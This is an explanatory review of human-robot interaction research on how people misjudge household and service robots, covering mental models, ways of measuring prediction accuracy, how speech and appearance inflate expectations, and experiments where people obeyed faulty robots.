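# How users misjudge what household and service robots will do

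## What counts as misjudging a robot, and how is it measured?

Household and service robots are machines that move around and do physical work in places where people live, work or receive care. People who share a room with one are constantly predicting what it will do, such as whether the vacuum cleaner will notice the phone cable, whether the hospital cart will stop at the corner, or whether the arm can hold a full glass. These predictions are often wrong, and researchers in human-robot interaction study how often, why, and with what consequences, which may include a dirty corner, a broken vase or an injured foot.

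Most household and service robots are simple. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, including robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. It counted almost 250,000 sold for professional use. Of these, 117,500 were transport and logistics machines, a group that includes autonomous mobile robots, which are wheeled vehicles that plan their own path around obstacles and are common in warehouses and hospitals. The federation's figures cover 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry, so the real totals are presumably higher.

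Humanoids are still rare. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, all for commercial use, and the first models for the home are only now arriving. Mielnik reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, was due in American homes at the end of 2026 for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would steer it at first. By late October it was on sale, but a person in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). An owner who watches NEO fold a shirt under remote control learns what the operator can do with the robot's hands, but hardly anything about what the robot will manage alone.

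The people predicting what a robot will do vary as much as the robots. An owner chose the robot and can watch it for months, while a visitor comes across it in the hallway with no explanation. Warehouse workers and nurses usually get some training on a robot that someone else bought. A patient may get no training and be unable to step out of its way.

### Three kinds of prediction

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a robot perceives, decides and acts, which the person uses to predict its behavior. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes mental models in general as an internal simulation of one's surroundings, on which both awareness and planning depend. For example, an owner who lifts a cable off the floor before starting the vacuum cleaner has imagined the machine running and jamming on it. She doesn't need to understand the electronics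 to do this. Her model only has to give the right answer in the situations she meets, so a bad model can last a long time.

People use such a model to predict what the robot can perceive, what it can do, and what it will do next. An error about one of these can look just like an error about another. Suppose a user asks a robot for a mug and nothing happens. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, sorted out the possible reasons for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which people with severe motor impairments steer jointly with its software. They separate beliefs about objects from beliefs about actions, and then separate what holds in general from what holds right now. Their examples make the scheme concrete:

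- The user asks for a pineapple, and the robot's database has no such object.
- The user asks for a purple mug, and the robot's cameras have not located one in this scene.
- The user asks the robot to cut an apple, and nobody has trained it to cut.
- The user asks it to pour from a thermos. It can pour, but its software has no record that the arm is already holding the thermos, so the action stays blocked.

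The pineapple and the mug are errors about perception, including what the robot can recognise at all, and the apple and the thermos are errors about ability. The distinction between general and current errors is more useful to the person in the wheelchair. She can often fix the problem with the mug by moving to give the camera a better view, and she can fix the one with the thermos by telling the robot what it is holding. She can do little about the pineapple or the apple, because teaching a robot new objects and skills often takes an expert.

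A person can know what a robot sees and what it can do without knowing which way it will turn. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) describe people who have to walk past a robotic arm that is putting objects into a box. People who are confident that the arm will stay near the box pass close by, while those who think it may swing to a new spot keep well away. What the arm can grip doesn't matter to either group. Visitors, patients and most warehouse workers mainly need to predict the robot's next movement correctly.

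### Which mistakes are dangerous

The obvious danger is expecting too much. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, treat trust as a set of expectations about what a robot can do. People who give a robot a task it cannot manage end up disappointed, or come to harm if they find out too late. One of their examples is a robot that can entertain or even tutor a child but cannot recognise that the child is choking on a toy. A parent who leaves the room because the robot can tutor has seriously misjudged what it can perceive.

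That parent's error is a case of overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. People can overtrust even a reliable robot, and the more reliable it is, the less practice they get at catching its failures. Malle and colleagues argue that a car that drives itself nearly all the time turns its driver into a passenger, who reads or naps and cannot take the wheel fast enough in the rare moment when he needs to.

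Users who expect too little of a robot mostly waste its abilities. Besch and colleagues include a case in which a user asks why the robot arm cannot pick up a thermos, although it can. Owners with such beliefs do the job themselves or supervise the robot unnecessarily.

When people misjudge a robot's senses or skills, overestimates are dangerous and underestimates are only wasteful, but underestimating its reach, speed or force can also be dangerous. For example, a visitor may sit too close to a robot arm because he thinks it cannot reach his chair, or too close to a parked mower because he thinks it will not start by itself. The danger depends on what the person does because of the error and on who or what nearby could be hurt or damaged, so overestimating how well a robot vacuum cleans corners only leaves some dust behind.

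The outcome that matters most is harmful surprise, meaning robot behaviour that the person did not expect and that causes injury, damage, loss of privacy or a dangerous reaction. An owner who thinks NEO is autonomous and undresses in front of it while an operator looks through its cameras has suffered a harmful surprise, although nothing broke. A patient who jumps back from a robot cart and falls has also suffered one, even if the cart was about to stop.

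### How researchers measure it

The most direct measure is forward simulation. A researcher describes or shows a situation, asks people what the robot will do, and compares their answers with what it does. The share of correct answers is a person's objective understanding. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, built such a test for nursing staff who worked with a robot that patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones. In one question, staff had to predict what the robot would do after raising a "closed door" alarm. The options included waiting by the door, continuing the patrol, and avoiding the room until someone dealt with the alarm. A correct answer scored one and a wrong answer zero.

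After each answer, the staff also rated how sure they were of it, from 1 to 7. This rating measures subjective understanding, or how well a person believes they understand the robot. Studies often use it as an easy substitute for objective understanding. That is a mistake, because in this care centre subjective understanding rose over five weeks on points where accuracy did not. Gebellí and colleagues put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but warn against comparing them directly, because they come from different kinds of question; comparing their trends is fair.

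Some questions in this test are about how the robot works, such as how it detects a closed door, rather than what it will do. Strictly speaking, these questions do not test forward simulation, and they are relevant to prediction only in unusual cases. This robot registered a door as closed when it found no free path into the room. A nurse who thinks it looks for a door handle will usually predict its behavior correctly, but not when a trolley blocks an open doorway.

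Confidence ratings are quicker to collect. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online to judge robot arms doing kitchen chores. For each of 16 tasks, participants saw the request, a still picture and varying amounts of information about the robot's past or expected performance. They rated how strongly they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. They then watched a video of it succeeding or failing, chosen at random so that the probability of seeing a success matched the robot's real task success rate (the share of attempts it completes).

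To turn those ratings into predictions, the researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as forecasts of success and everything else as forecasts of failure. Only an estimate of the success rate on the task itself significantly improved accuracy, and participants who had one were right 61.9% of the time. Accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a fixed guess. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so a participant who always predicted success would have done slightly better. The coding probably explains part of this gap, since it treats every "neutral" as a forecast of failure.

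Calibration is the match between how confident people are in a robot and how often it succeeds. To measure it, a researcher collects all the cases in which people were, say, 90% sure of success and checks whether the robot succeeded in about 90% of them. Good calibration matters most for robots with middling success rates. In 30 unfamiliar homes, humanoids made by the Californian company Figure completed 56% of trials of household tasks such as making beds, according to the company (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). An owner who always expected such a robot to succeed would be wrong 44% of the time.

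Sheidlower and colleagues found a hint of poor calibration. When participants chose the highest level of confidence, "strongly agree," the estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. But nobody knows what percentage those participants had in mind, and researchers have to ask for one to measure calibration properly.

Researchers can ask people to rate their surprise after the event, as Sheidlower and colleagues did after each video. People then do not have to put a forecast into words beforehand, and the rating can pick up odd behaviour that no questionnaire writer thought to ask about. However, a person with no expectations may report little surprise, and people tend to remember having expected what happened even when they did not.

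What people do near a robot can reveal what they expect of it without any questions. Brooks and Szafir tested this with 102 people online, who moved a figure across a grid past a virtual "robot" that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. Their method assumes that a person holding mental model $m$ in situation $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s, m) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{Q(s,m,a)}$$

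Here $Q$ is how well the action should turn out if the robot behaves as $m$ predicts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying these probabilities along a person's path gives the probability of that path under each candidate model. If all the models start out equally likely, the one that makes the path most probable is the best guess at what the person believes. A wide detour, for instance, is unlikely from someone who thinks the robot will stand still.

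Participants' paths carried information about their mental models of the robot, though Brooks and Szafir caution that the inference can be noisy. They had told participants how the robot would move, and let them start each round only after they correctly answered which way it would go next. The study therefore shows that correct beliefs can be detected from how people move. It doesn't show whether wrong beliefs would be as easy to detect around a real robot that could hurt people.

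Injury counts measure the outcome everybody cares about, but they are the hardest measure to use. They need a denominator, such as hours worked beside the robot. Injury records also seldom include what the injured person expected, so an injury caused by misjudging a vehicle can look the same as one caused by a failed brake. Small studies can miss harm because it is rare. If one request in twenty ends in a breakage, a trial of ten requests will have no breakages about 60% of the time. Video experiments, such as the one by Sheidlower and colleagues, cannot measure harm at all.

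Many studies report trust or comfort instead, but neither measures whether people predict correctly. If trust is an expectation, as Malle and colleagues have it, then a trust score records what people expect the robot to do, but not whether it does it. Comfort scores can even mislead. In the kitchen-chore study, high success rates made people more comfortable with the robot, while descriptions of how it might fail did not, although most participants called those descriptions useful. A comfort score would therefore miss the benefit of warning an owner that the robot may drop a vase, which is that she can be ready to catch it.

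### A worked example

In an invented example, a household makes 100 requests of a robot. The robot succeeds on 70 and fails on 30, and 5 of the failures break something.

User A always expects success. Users B and C each expect failure on 20 requests, 12 of which do fail. User B's 12 include 4 of the 5 breakages, while User C's are all harmless failures, such as a towel left unfolded.

| Invented user | Failures expected | Failures not expected | Accuracy | Harmful surprises |
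| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 30 | 70% | 5 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 74% | 1 |
| C | 12 | 18 | 74% | 5 |

B correctly predicts 12 failures and 62 successes, for a total of 74. B is four points more accurate than A and avoids four of the five harmful surprises. C is as accurate as B but no safer than A. A small gain in accuracy can therefore remove most of the harm or none of it, depending on which failures people learn to predict.

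Calibration is also an incomplete measure. A fourth user who says "70% sure" before every request is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which five requests to worry about.

The drawback of B's foresight is that 8 of the 20 requests B distrusted would have gone well. Foresight also helps only if B acts on it, by cancelling the request or standing by to catch the vase. If B expects the breakage but does nothing, the vase still breaks, even though B isn't surprised.

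An accuracy score from 100 requests has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a study of that size could easily miss the difference between A and B. Accuracy alone would not distinguish B from C, whatever the size of the study.

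## What makes people expect abilities a robot does not have?

Someone who meets a robot for the first time can judge it only by its body, whether it talks, the first thing it does, and any films or company demonstration videos she remembers. People usually guess what else it can do by treating it as a version of something they already know, such as a person, a dog or a vacuum cleaner.

*Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Lau and colleagues, 2005) tested how much people rely on their knowledge of other people when they judge a robot. Students in Hong Kong (60 in the first experiment, 48 in the second) watched a video of a humanoid robot talking to a Chinese experimenter. Half heard the robot speak Cantonese and were told that a Hong Kong university had built it. The other half heard it speak English and were told that it came from a university in New York. All the students then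 looked at photographs of 14 landmarks and estimated the chance that the robot could identify each one.

In the first experiment, students gave the Hong Kong robot an 83% chance of recognising landmarks that mainly Hong Kongers know, and the New York robot only 64%. For landmarks that mainly New Yorkers know, the robot's origin made almost no difference to the estimates. The estimates correlated closely with those that students had made about people in an earlier study (0.85 for the Hong Kong robot and 0.76 for the New York one). The students also expected the robot to know more landmarks overall than a person would.

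This is a reasonable way to guess, since engineers in Hong Kong might well load a robot with local information. But the students had seen no evidence that it could recognise any building. Lee and colleagues never tested the robot on the landmarks, so they learned where the expectations came from but not how wrong they were.

### Speech and speed

A robot's voice also affects what people think it can do with its hands. For *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* (2014), Cha, Dragan and colleagues filmed a two-armed robot called HERB fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. HERB chatted with the actor about a sports game in half the videos, and dropped the meal in half. Forty-eight people online each watched two of the four videos, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the robot could do 14 physical jobs, including laundry and child care, and social ones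 such as understanding their emotions.

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa ran a larger experiment in 2015, reported in *Perceived Robot Capability*. They recruited 225 people and kept the 186 who passed checks on whether they had followed the videos. They also added a second kind of speech, in which HERB only gave warnings such as "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards." In a small separate test of speed, HERB took 2.3 minutes to fetch the meal in one video and half that time in another.

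| Change in the video | Physical rating | Social rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent to speaking (2014) | 4.62 to 5.20 | 2.48 to 5.81 |
| Silent to speaking (2015) | 4.35 to 4.74 | 2.02 to 4.92 |
| Dropped meal to fetched meal (2014) | 4.01 to 5.80 | no significant change |
| Dropped meal to fetched meal (2015) | 4.04 to 5.30 | no significant change |
| Slow to fast (2015) | 3.66 to 4.00, not significant | no significant change |

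Part of the rise in HERB's social rating was justified, because a robot that speaks can pass on news or announce its next move, and both were on the list. The rise in its physical rating is harder to defend, because HERB did the same job with the same arms whether or not it talked. People who saw the robot talk rated it higher at laundry than people who saw it silent, and the two ratings could not both be right. It is unknown which was closer, because nobody tested HERB on laundry and compared the results with people's predictions.

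The second experiment may not independently confirm the first. Both papers report the same age range, mean age (32.13) and average familiarity with robots (2.54) for their participants, so the 48 people may well be among the 225.

Doubling the speed of the robot HERB seems to have raised people's expectations of its housework about as much as having it chat about basketball. The faster robot gained 0.34 points on the physical scale, and the talking robot gained 0.39. Cha and colleagues concluded that doubling a robot's speed hardly changes what people think it can do. Viewers noticed the difference, but some said that HERB was still too slow, and others that its speed had no bearing on other tasks. The conclusion is shaky because the speed test had far fewer participants, so a gain as large as the one from speech could easily fail to reach significance. The exact number of participants is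 unclear, since the paper reports 20 recruits and 14 participants, while its statistical test implies 26.

The kind of speech also affected how viewers rated HERB's physical ability. When HERB fetched the meal, the chatty version scored 5.59 and the version that gave warnings scored 5.18. When it dropped the meal, the chatty version scored slightly lower than the other, at 3.93 against 4.14. Viewers' comments, though not measurements, suggest why. They said the warnings "revealed its limitations", and those who had heard them were less surprised by the drop. Several viewers also found the warnings tiresome.

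Cha and colleagues had to script HERB's small talk. A robot that runs on a language model can talk about almost anything, so its speech is a much worse guide to its other abilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Descartes took the appropriate use of words as the only reliable outward sign of thought. *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of history only people produced fluent and responsive language, so it made sense to assume a mind behind the words.

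People working with a talking robot seem to expect abilities it does not have. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot with a language model made small talk during a shared task. One participant mentioned misplaced vacation photos, heard a sympathetic reply and called the robot "really intelligent". Others felt obliged to answer when it spoke. When someone asked whether it was the robot they had passed in another building, it replied that it probably was. The researchers recommend telling participants afterwards that such answers may be wrong.

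Robots' physical skills have not kept up with their conversational skills, and NEO still needs its remote operator for most tasks, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). An owner who judges a home robot by how well it talks about a recipe will probably overestimate how well it can cook.

### Bodies and design metaphors

Before a robot speaks or moves, people judge it by its body. The body may resemble a cat, a car or a person, which designers call the robot's design metaphor. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) gives the example that people are more likely to expect speech from a robot with a mouth than from one with a beak.

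Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, collected people's expectations of 165 robots. They showed Americans front and side views of each robot online. In three surveys, 382 people named what the robots looked like, 803 rated their social traits and 805 rated what they could probably do.

Robots that looked good at moving around and handling objects also got higher ratings for seeing, hearing and expressing themselves without words. The correlations between these expected abilities were all above 0.63. This resembles the effect of HERB's voice, where one noticeable ability raised ratings for an unrelated one. But the correlations could partly reflect good reasoning, because a company that gives a robot good arms usually gives it decent cameras as well. The survey did not compare the ratings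 with the robots' actual abilities.

On a scale from −3 to 3, expected perception averaged 0.95 for humanlike robots, 0.26 for machine-like ones and −0.14 for animal-like ones. Expected competence was similar for machine-like (0.90) and humanlike robots (0.86), and lower for animal-like ones (0.50). Individual ratings varied a great deal, and the broad type of body explained only about 5% of the variation in expected perception and less than 2% in expected competence.

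People also seem to expect a robot to share specific traits with whatever it resembles. They expected a robot that looked like a baby to perceive less than one that looked like a toddler, and one that looked like a toddler to perceive less than one that looked like an adult. The more closely a robot resembled a dog, the more they expected it to perceive. A closer resemblance to a cat raised only their expectations of how well it could move and handle things. Dennler and colleagues suggest that Americans think of dogs as attentive and cats as dexterous. A closer resemblance to a vacuum cleaner also raised expectations of movement, presumably because vacuum cleaners travel around rooms.

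People expected robots that looked more like toys to perceive less. This mistake can be harmful, because a toy-like robot with a camera and a microphone may record a family that thinks it cannot see or hear. Apart from this privacy risk, underestimating a robot's senses only wastes its abilities.

In *Singing the Body Electric*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024) tested how well a statistical model could predict people's existing ratings of the same 165 robots from the robots' appearance. Using a list of physical features, such as height, the model predicted ratings of expected movement and handling with about 73% less error than guessing the average for every robot. For expected perception, the reduction was only about 32%. This makes sense because a robot's arms are easy to count in a photograph, while its software is invisible and a camera is easy to miss.

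The metaphors people had used for the robots, such as "a dog" or "a kiosk", predicted their ratings no better than guessing the average. The metaphors may still matter to people, because the researchers used a language model to turn them into numbers, and those numbers may not have captured what a dog or a kiosk can physically do.

Photographs are also a weak test of what people will expect of a robot in their own kitchen. Dennler and colleagues treat their 2022 ratings as starting points that people may revise after interacting with the robot.

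### Correcting a robot that was a person

When people start working with a robot, they talk to it much as they would to a person. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking 42 people to direct a "trainee robot" as it sorted twelve items of clothing into four baskets. A professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot, and nobody had told the participants in advance that it would be a human.

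The actor made no deliberate errors with 16 participants. With the other 26, the actor got six of the last eight items wrong, most often by dropping them in the wrong basket. For half of these 26, the actor helped correct a mistake once the participant pointed it out. The other half had to retrieve the item themselves and repeat the instruction.

Many participants treated an error as a chance to teach. They repeated themselves more loudly, added detail about which basket they meant, or explained what had gone wrong. One participant, after the actor threw a garment at them, laughed and said, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket." Another gave an instruction closer to machine control, specifying an angle of 45 degrees. Some saw a mistake coming and said "no" to stop it, and one gave up and picked up the item for the actor. Reactions weakened with practice. Someone who laughed and leaned forward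 at the first error might only smile and say "ok" at the fourth.

Some participants blamed themselves, apologising or wondering whether their instructions had been wrong. Barnard and colleagues counted 31 uses of "sorry" on items with errors and 15 on items without, and 420 uses of "please" against 244. They class both words as apologetic, but "please" may be more common on items with errors only because an error leads to more requests.

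To act on these corrections, a listener would need to interpret "on your right" from their own position, follow a pointing finger, and learn what a basket is from an explanation. The actor could do all of this, but a real laundry robot might be able to do none of it. A user who blames her own wording for the robot's failure may keep rephrasing a request that the robot cannot carry out however she words it.

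Participants could see that the "robot" was a person in sunglasses, so their saying "please" to it is poor evidence that people say it to machines. Barnard and colleagues reply that the laughter and smiles they saw also occur in studies with real robots, and they plan to repeat the task with a robot arm. Some participants used phrases they would use with a smart assistant, and some said that the human form made it hard to know how much the "robot" understood. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict what the "robot" would do next.

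### Is human likeness to blame?

Critics often blame inflated expectations on robots' human appearance. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design, argues that a humanoid's appearance immediately sets expectations about its intelligence and ability. If the robot falls short, users may quickly lose trust in it, stop using it or misuse it. Experiments support only part of this argument.

People readily attribute thoughts and wishes to robots that look nothing like a human. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people in Britain what explanations they would expect from a home robot for various household actions. Each person saw one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, which has a single arm with a gripper; the humanoid Nao; or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. They score about 10, 46 and 97 out of 100 in a database that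 rates human likeness. The share of explanations that implied a mind was 64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine.

The 64% is a generous count because Kopecka and Such included explanations like "The fridge was empty", reasoning that the robot must have perceived the fridge. They applied the same rule to all three robots, so the comparison between them is fair. The figure was only ten percentage points higher for Nadine, a near-replica of a woman, than for a gripper on a stand. Participants were also no more likely to describe Nadine as intelligent or autonomous, perhaps because the survey had introduced every robot as autonomous.

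Other ratings suggest that human likeness mainly changes what people expect of a robot's social qualities. In *Embodied Digital Technologies* (2022), 324 of 459 people chose words related to competence for an industrial robot, and 347 did for an android. Only 41 chose words related to sociability for the industrial robot, compared with 304 for the android. People in *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* (2019) rated an "iconic" robot as more competent than a more humanlike one. In *Calm beats cute* (2026), which covers companion robots that breathe, perceived human likeness predicted trustworthiness much more strongly than it predicted competence (coefficients of 0.58 and 0.14).

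Together with the study of 165 robots, these results suggest that a human shape leads people to expect a robot to notice more and be better company, but not necessarily to do its job better. This can be dangerous, since a friendly face might make a parent more likely to rely on a tutoring robot to notice a choking child. However, all of these studies collected ratings or descriptions, and none checked whether people with a humanlike robot made worse predictions about what it would do.

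There is less evidence from people's contact with real robots. IoT World Today's *Humans Accept Robots* describes a study in which the toy-like Misty and the more humanoid QTRobot had the same voice, personality and facial expressions. People felt more of a connection with Misty. Micol Spitale, the study's first author, thought QTRobot's users may have expected it to behave like a human and come away "slightly underwhelmed". This is her interpretation, and the two robots also differ in ways other than how human they look.

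Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, think that much of this debate confuses human likeness with anthropomorphism. Human likeness is a property that designers give a robot, while anthropomorphism is an observer attributing human qualities to it. For example, if a robot with eyes backs away from someone, she may conclude that it is frightened or that it is politely making room. The eyes are the same in both cases, but she would expect different behaviour next. Researchers have also called very different robots "humanlike", so it is hard to tell which features mislead people.

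Phillips and de Visser would rather use anthropomorphism than try to eliminate it, which they think may be too difficult. They cite a meta-analysis that found it improved interaction with robots, though the size of the benefit varied widely with the task and the design. The case for using it is strongest for people with no training. A visitor who sees a face knows which side of the robot is the front and may try talking to it, which is useful if the robot understands speech. Participants in the laundry study could start giving instructions at once because they already knew how to talk and point.

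Two papers on an industrial robot arm tested whether such cues improve people's predictions. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), 42 people predicted which of several targets the arm would move to. A screen on the robot showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or nothing. The eyes drew people's gaze to the correct target sooner but didn't significantly improve their predictions, and many participants said they had rarely used the cues.

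The researchers then told new participants what the cues meant, made the cues' directions easier to read and demonstrated the cues beforehand. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports two experiments with 42 people each, in which the eyes now led to faster predictions. When the eyes pointed to the wrong target, people temporarily responded more slowly.

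So even a cue as familiar as a pair of eyes needed some explanation before it helped people, and it helped them predict only where the arm would go next, not what it could lift or see. The eyes were drawings on a screen. A worker could be badly mistaken if she assumed that the robot had noticed her because the eyes were facing her, or that its camera covered as much of the room as she could see.

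## Why do people go along with a robot that has just failed?

A robot's first visible mistake gives people better evidence about it than its looks or voice. They usually notice the mistake and think less of the robot. In several experiments they still did what it asked, while in others they gave up on a working robot after a single detour.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot they had just watched get lost. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and volunteers, mostly college students, followed it to a conference room. In some runs, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.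 The volunteers then sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article while smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seem to believe that robots "would never make mistakes". But those 13 had watched the robot make one, so they may have thought the mistake was irrelevant to finding an exit. A robot that cannot find a meeting room may still have the fire exits stored in its map, and there was an exit where this one pointed.

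The bad navigation may still have put people off a little, because an experiment with only 13 such people could miss a small effect.

People's behaviour in some smaller trials is harder to defend. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, yet people still followed it later. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Some people still followed its direction, and most did not take the safe way out, through the door they had entered by. Georgia Tech counts 42 volunteers in all, presumably including those in these trials.

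### Orange juice on a plant

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found similar obedience without an emergency. They invited 40 people, one at a time, to lunch at a "friend's" house, where a robot received them because the friend was out. The robot worked properly for some participants. For others, it did something other than what they had selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

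The robot then made four odd requests of participants: throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice.

Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy than the working one, but they obeyed it about as often. They were less willing to do something irreversible, so they seem to have considered the possible damage more than the robot's record. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would wrongly conclude that the faulty robot's users had become more careful.

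### Giving up after one detour

People were much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes on a computer screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way out of a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide. When the robot guided them badly, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53%.

The same researchers then built a virtual office, described in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2016). A robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or after an unnecessary detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. When the robot had taken the direct route, 71% of participants followed it to an exit, compared with 24% when it had taken the detour.

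Both robots had reached the meeting room and now led participants to an exit about as close as the nearest marked one. Participants who abandoned the robot were therefore no worse off, but in a real fire the robot might have information about which exit was blocked. People may also judge robots more harshly than other sources of help. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 55% of participants were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes than of mistakes by people or search engines.

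However, failure does not always lower trust. In the first robot-eyes experiment by Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, trust fell after an error-free round and rose after a round with errors, which surprised the researchers.

### Are they trusting the robot or the researchers?

Someone in a university experiment can reasonably assume that nobody will let her burn to death or ruin a stranger's belongings. If she goes along with a faulty robot for that reason, she has not misjudged it. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues report that eight of their 40 participants said they acted as they did because they were in an experiment. The true number may be higher, because the researchers did not ask about it directly.

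Washburn and colleagues add that volunteers have already agreed to take part, and people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They cite an older experiment in which housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let a survey team into their homes as those who had not.

Passers-by who do not know they are in an experiment are a better test. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask people to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the robot and watched through its camera, so letting it in meant a real loss of privacy. Signs at the doors warned against letting strangers in, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier.

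| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the plain robot in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Let the robot in with a cookie delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Let the plain robot out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The low figure for people alone fits the idea that laboratory volunteers obey partly because they feel protected. But most of them let the robot past when it had a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, so people also comply without an experimenter to reassure them. The robot had not failed beforehand, so the study is about obeying an unknown robot rather than forgiving a faulty one.

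People may be no more careless with robots than with strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

In 15 encounters somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these the robot got in. This is the study's most alarming result but also its weakest, because some people mentioned a bomb only in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked those who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations" and asked the others why they had refused. A student who had already opened the door could easily have thought of a bomb only when asked about her concerns.

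### Politeness, authority and time pressure

Booth and colleagues think people in groups let the robot in because they felt reassured by one another's presence. They also suggest that people may find it rude to shut a robot out, but they don't report anyone giving that as a motive. If politeness were the main reason, it would probably have worked on people who were alone too, but 13 of the 16 who were alone left the plain robot outside.

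There is more evidence that people defer to the robot's authority, but it conflicts. Georgia Tech's researchers suspected that the emergency robot had become an "authority figure", and several of its followers mentioned its illuminated sign. In the orange-juice study, 26 of the 40 participants said they followed instructions without questioning them, and one "felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions". A few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. But Washburn and colleagues say that nobody in that study cited the robot's authority as a reason. The disagreement may depend on whether saying "I was just following instructions" counts as citing authority.

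*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested a robot coach that asked people to keep practising after they wanted to stop. Most carried on, but fewer than with a human coach. Military cadets, who are used to taking orders, were no more obedient to the robot than civilians. So a robot can have some authority, but probably less than a person in the same role.

A plausible purpose may matter more than rank. Washburn and colleagues asked students in a university library to follow a delivery robot and drop off its packages. When the robot stopped outside a common room that looked private, only two of 11 students on their own took an unlabelled package inside, but five of seven did when the package had a name on it. The name gave them a reason to be there, much as the cookies gave the dormitory robot one.

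The library robot also stopped in front of a door marked "Emergency Exit Only. Alarm Will Sound." Nobody opened the door in 14 trials, even when the robot waited a full minute. Washburn and colleagues conclude that the students did not overtrust the robot, but it had only beeped at them and never asked them to open the door. One student compared himself to a delivery driver, who would leave the package outside. When the robot nudged the door, all three students who saw it thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. An error people see while deciding what to do may put them off more than one from a few minutes earlier.

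Time pressure could explain why people followed the robot in the staged fire, but it cannot explain the orange juice, since nobody was in a hurry. A countdown on the screen also did not make people follow the virtual robot that had taken a detour. Real smoke may affect people differently from a countdown. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may become more willing to hand responsibility to a robot, but the two fire experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

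One difference between the virtual office and the real building is what people noticed. The virtual office had a clearly visible exit sign, and 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit. In the real building, only about a third of participants noticed the doorway they had entered by, according to Washburn and colleagues. People may follow a robot they do not trust much if they see no alternative.

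A robot can distract people from the alternatives to following it. On a second library route, the robot stopped beside another emergency exit. Participants later said they had seen that exit in six of the 14 trials with a beeping robot, but in none of the six with a talking robot. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance.

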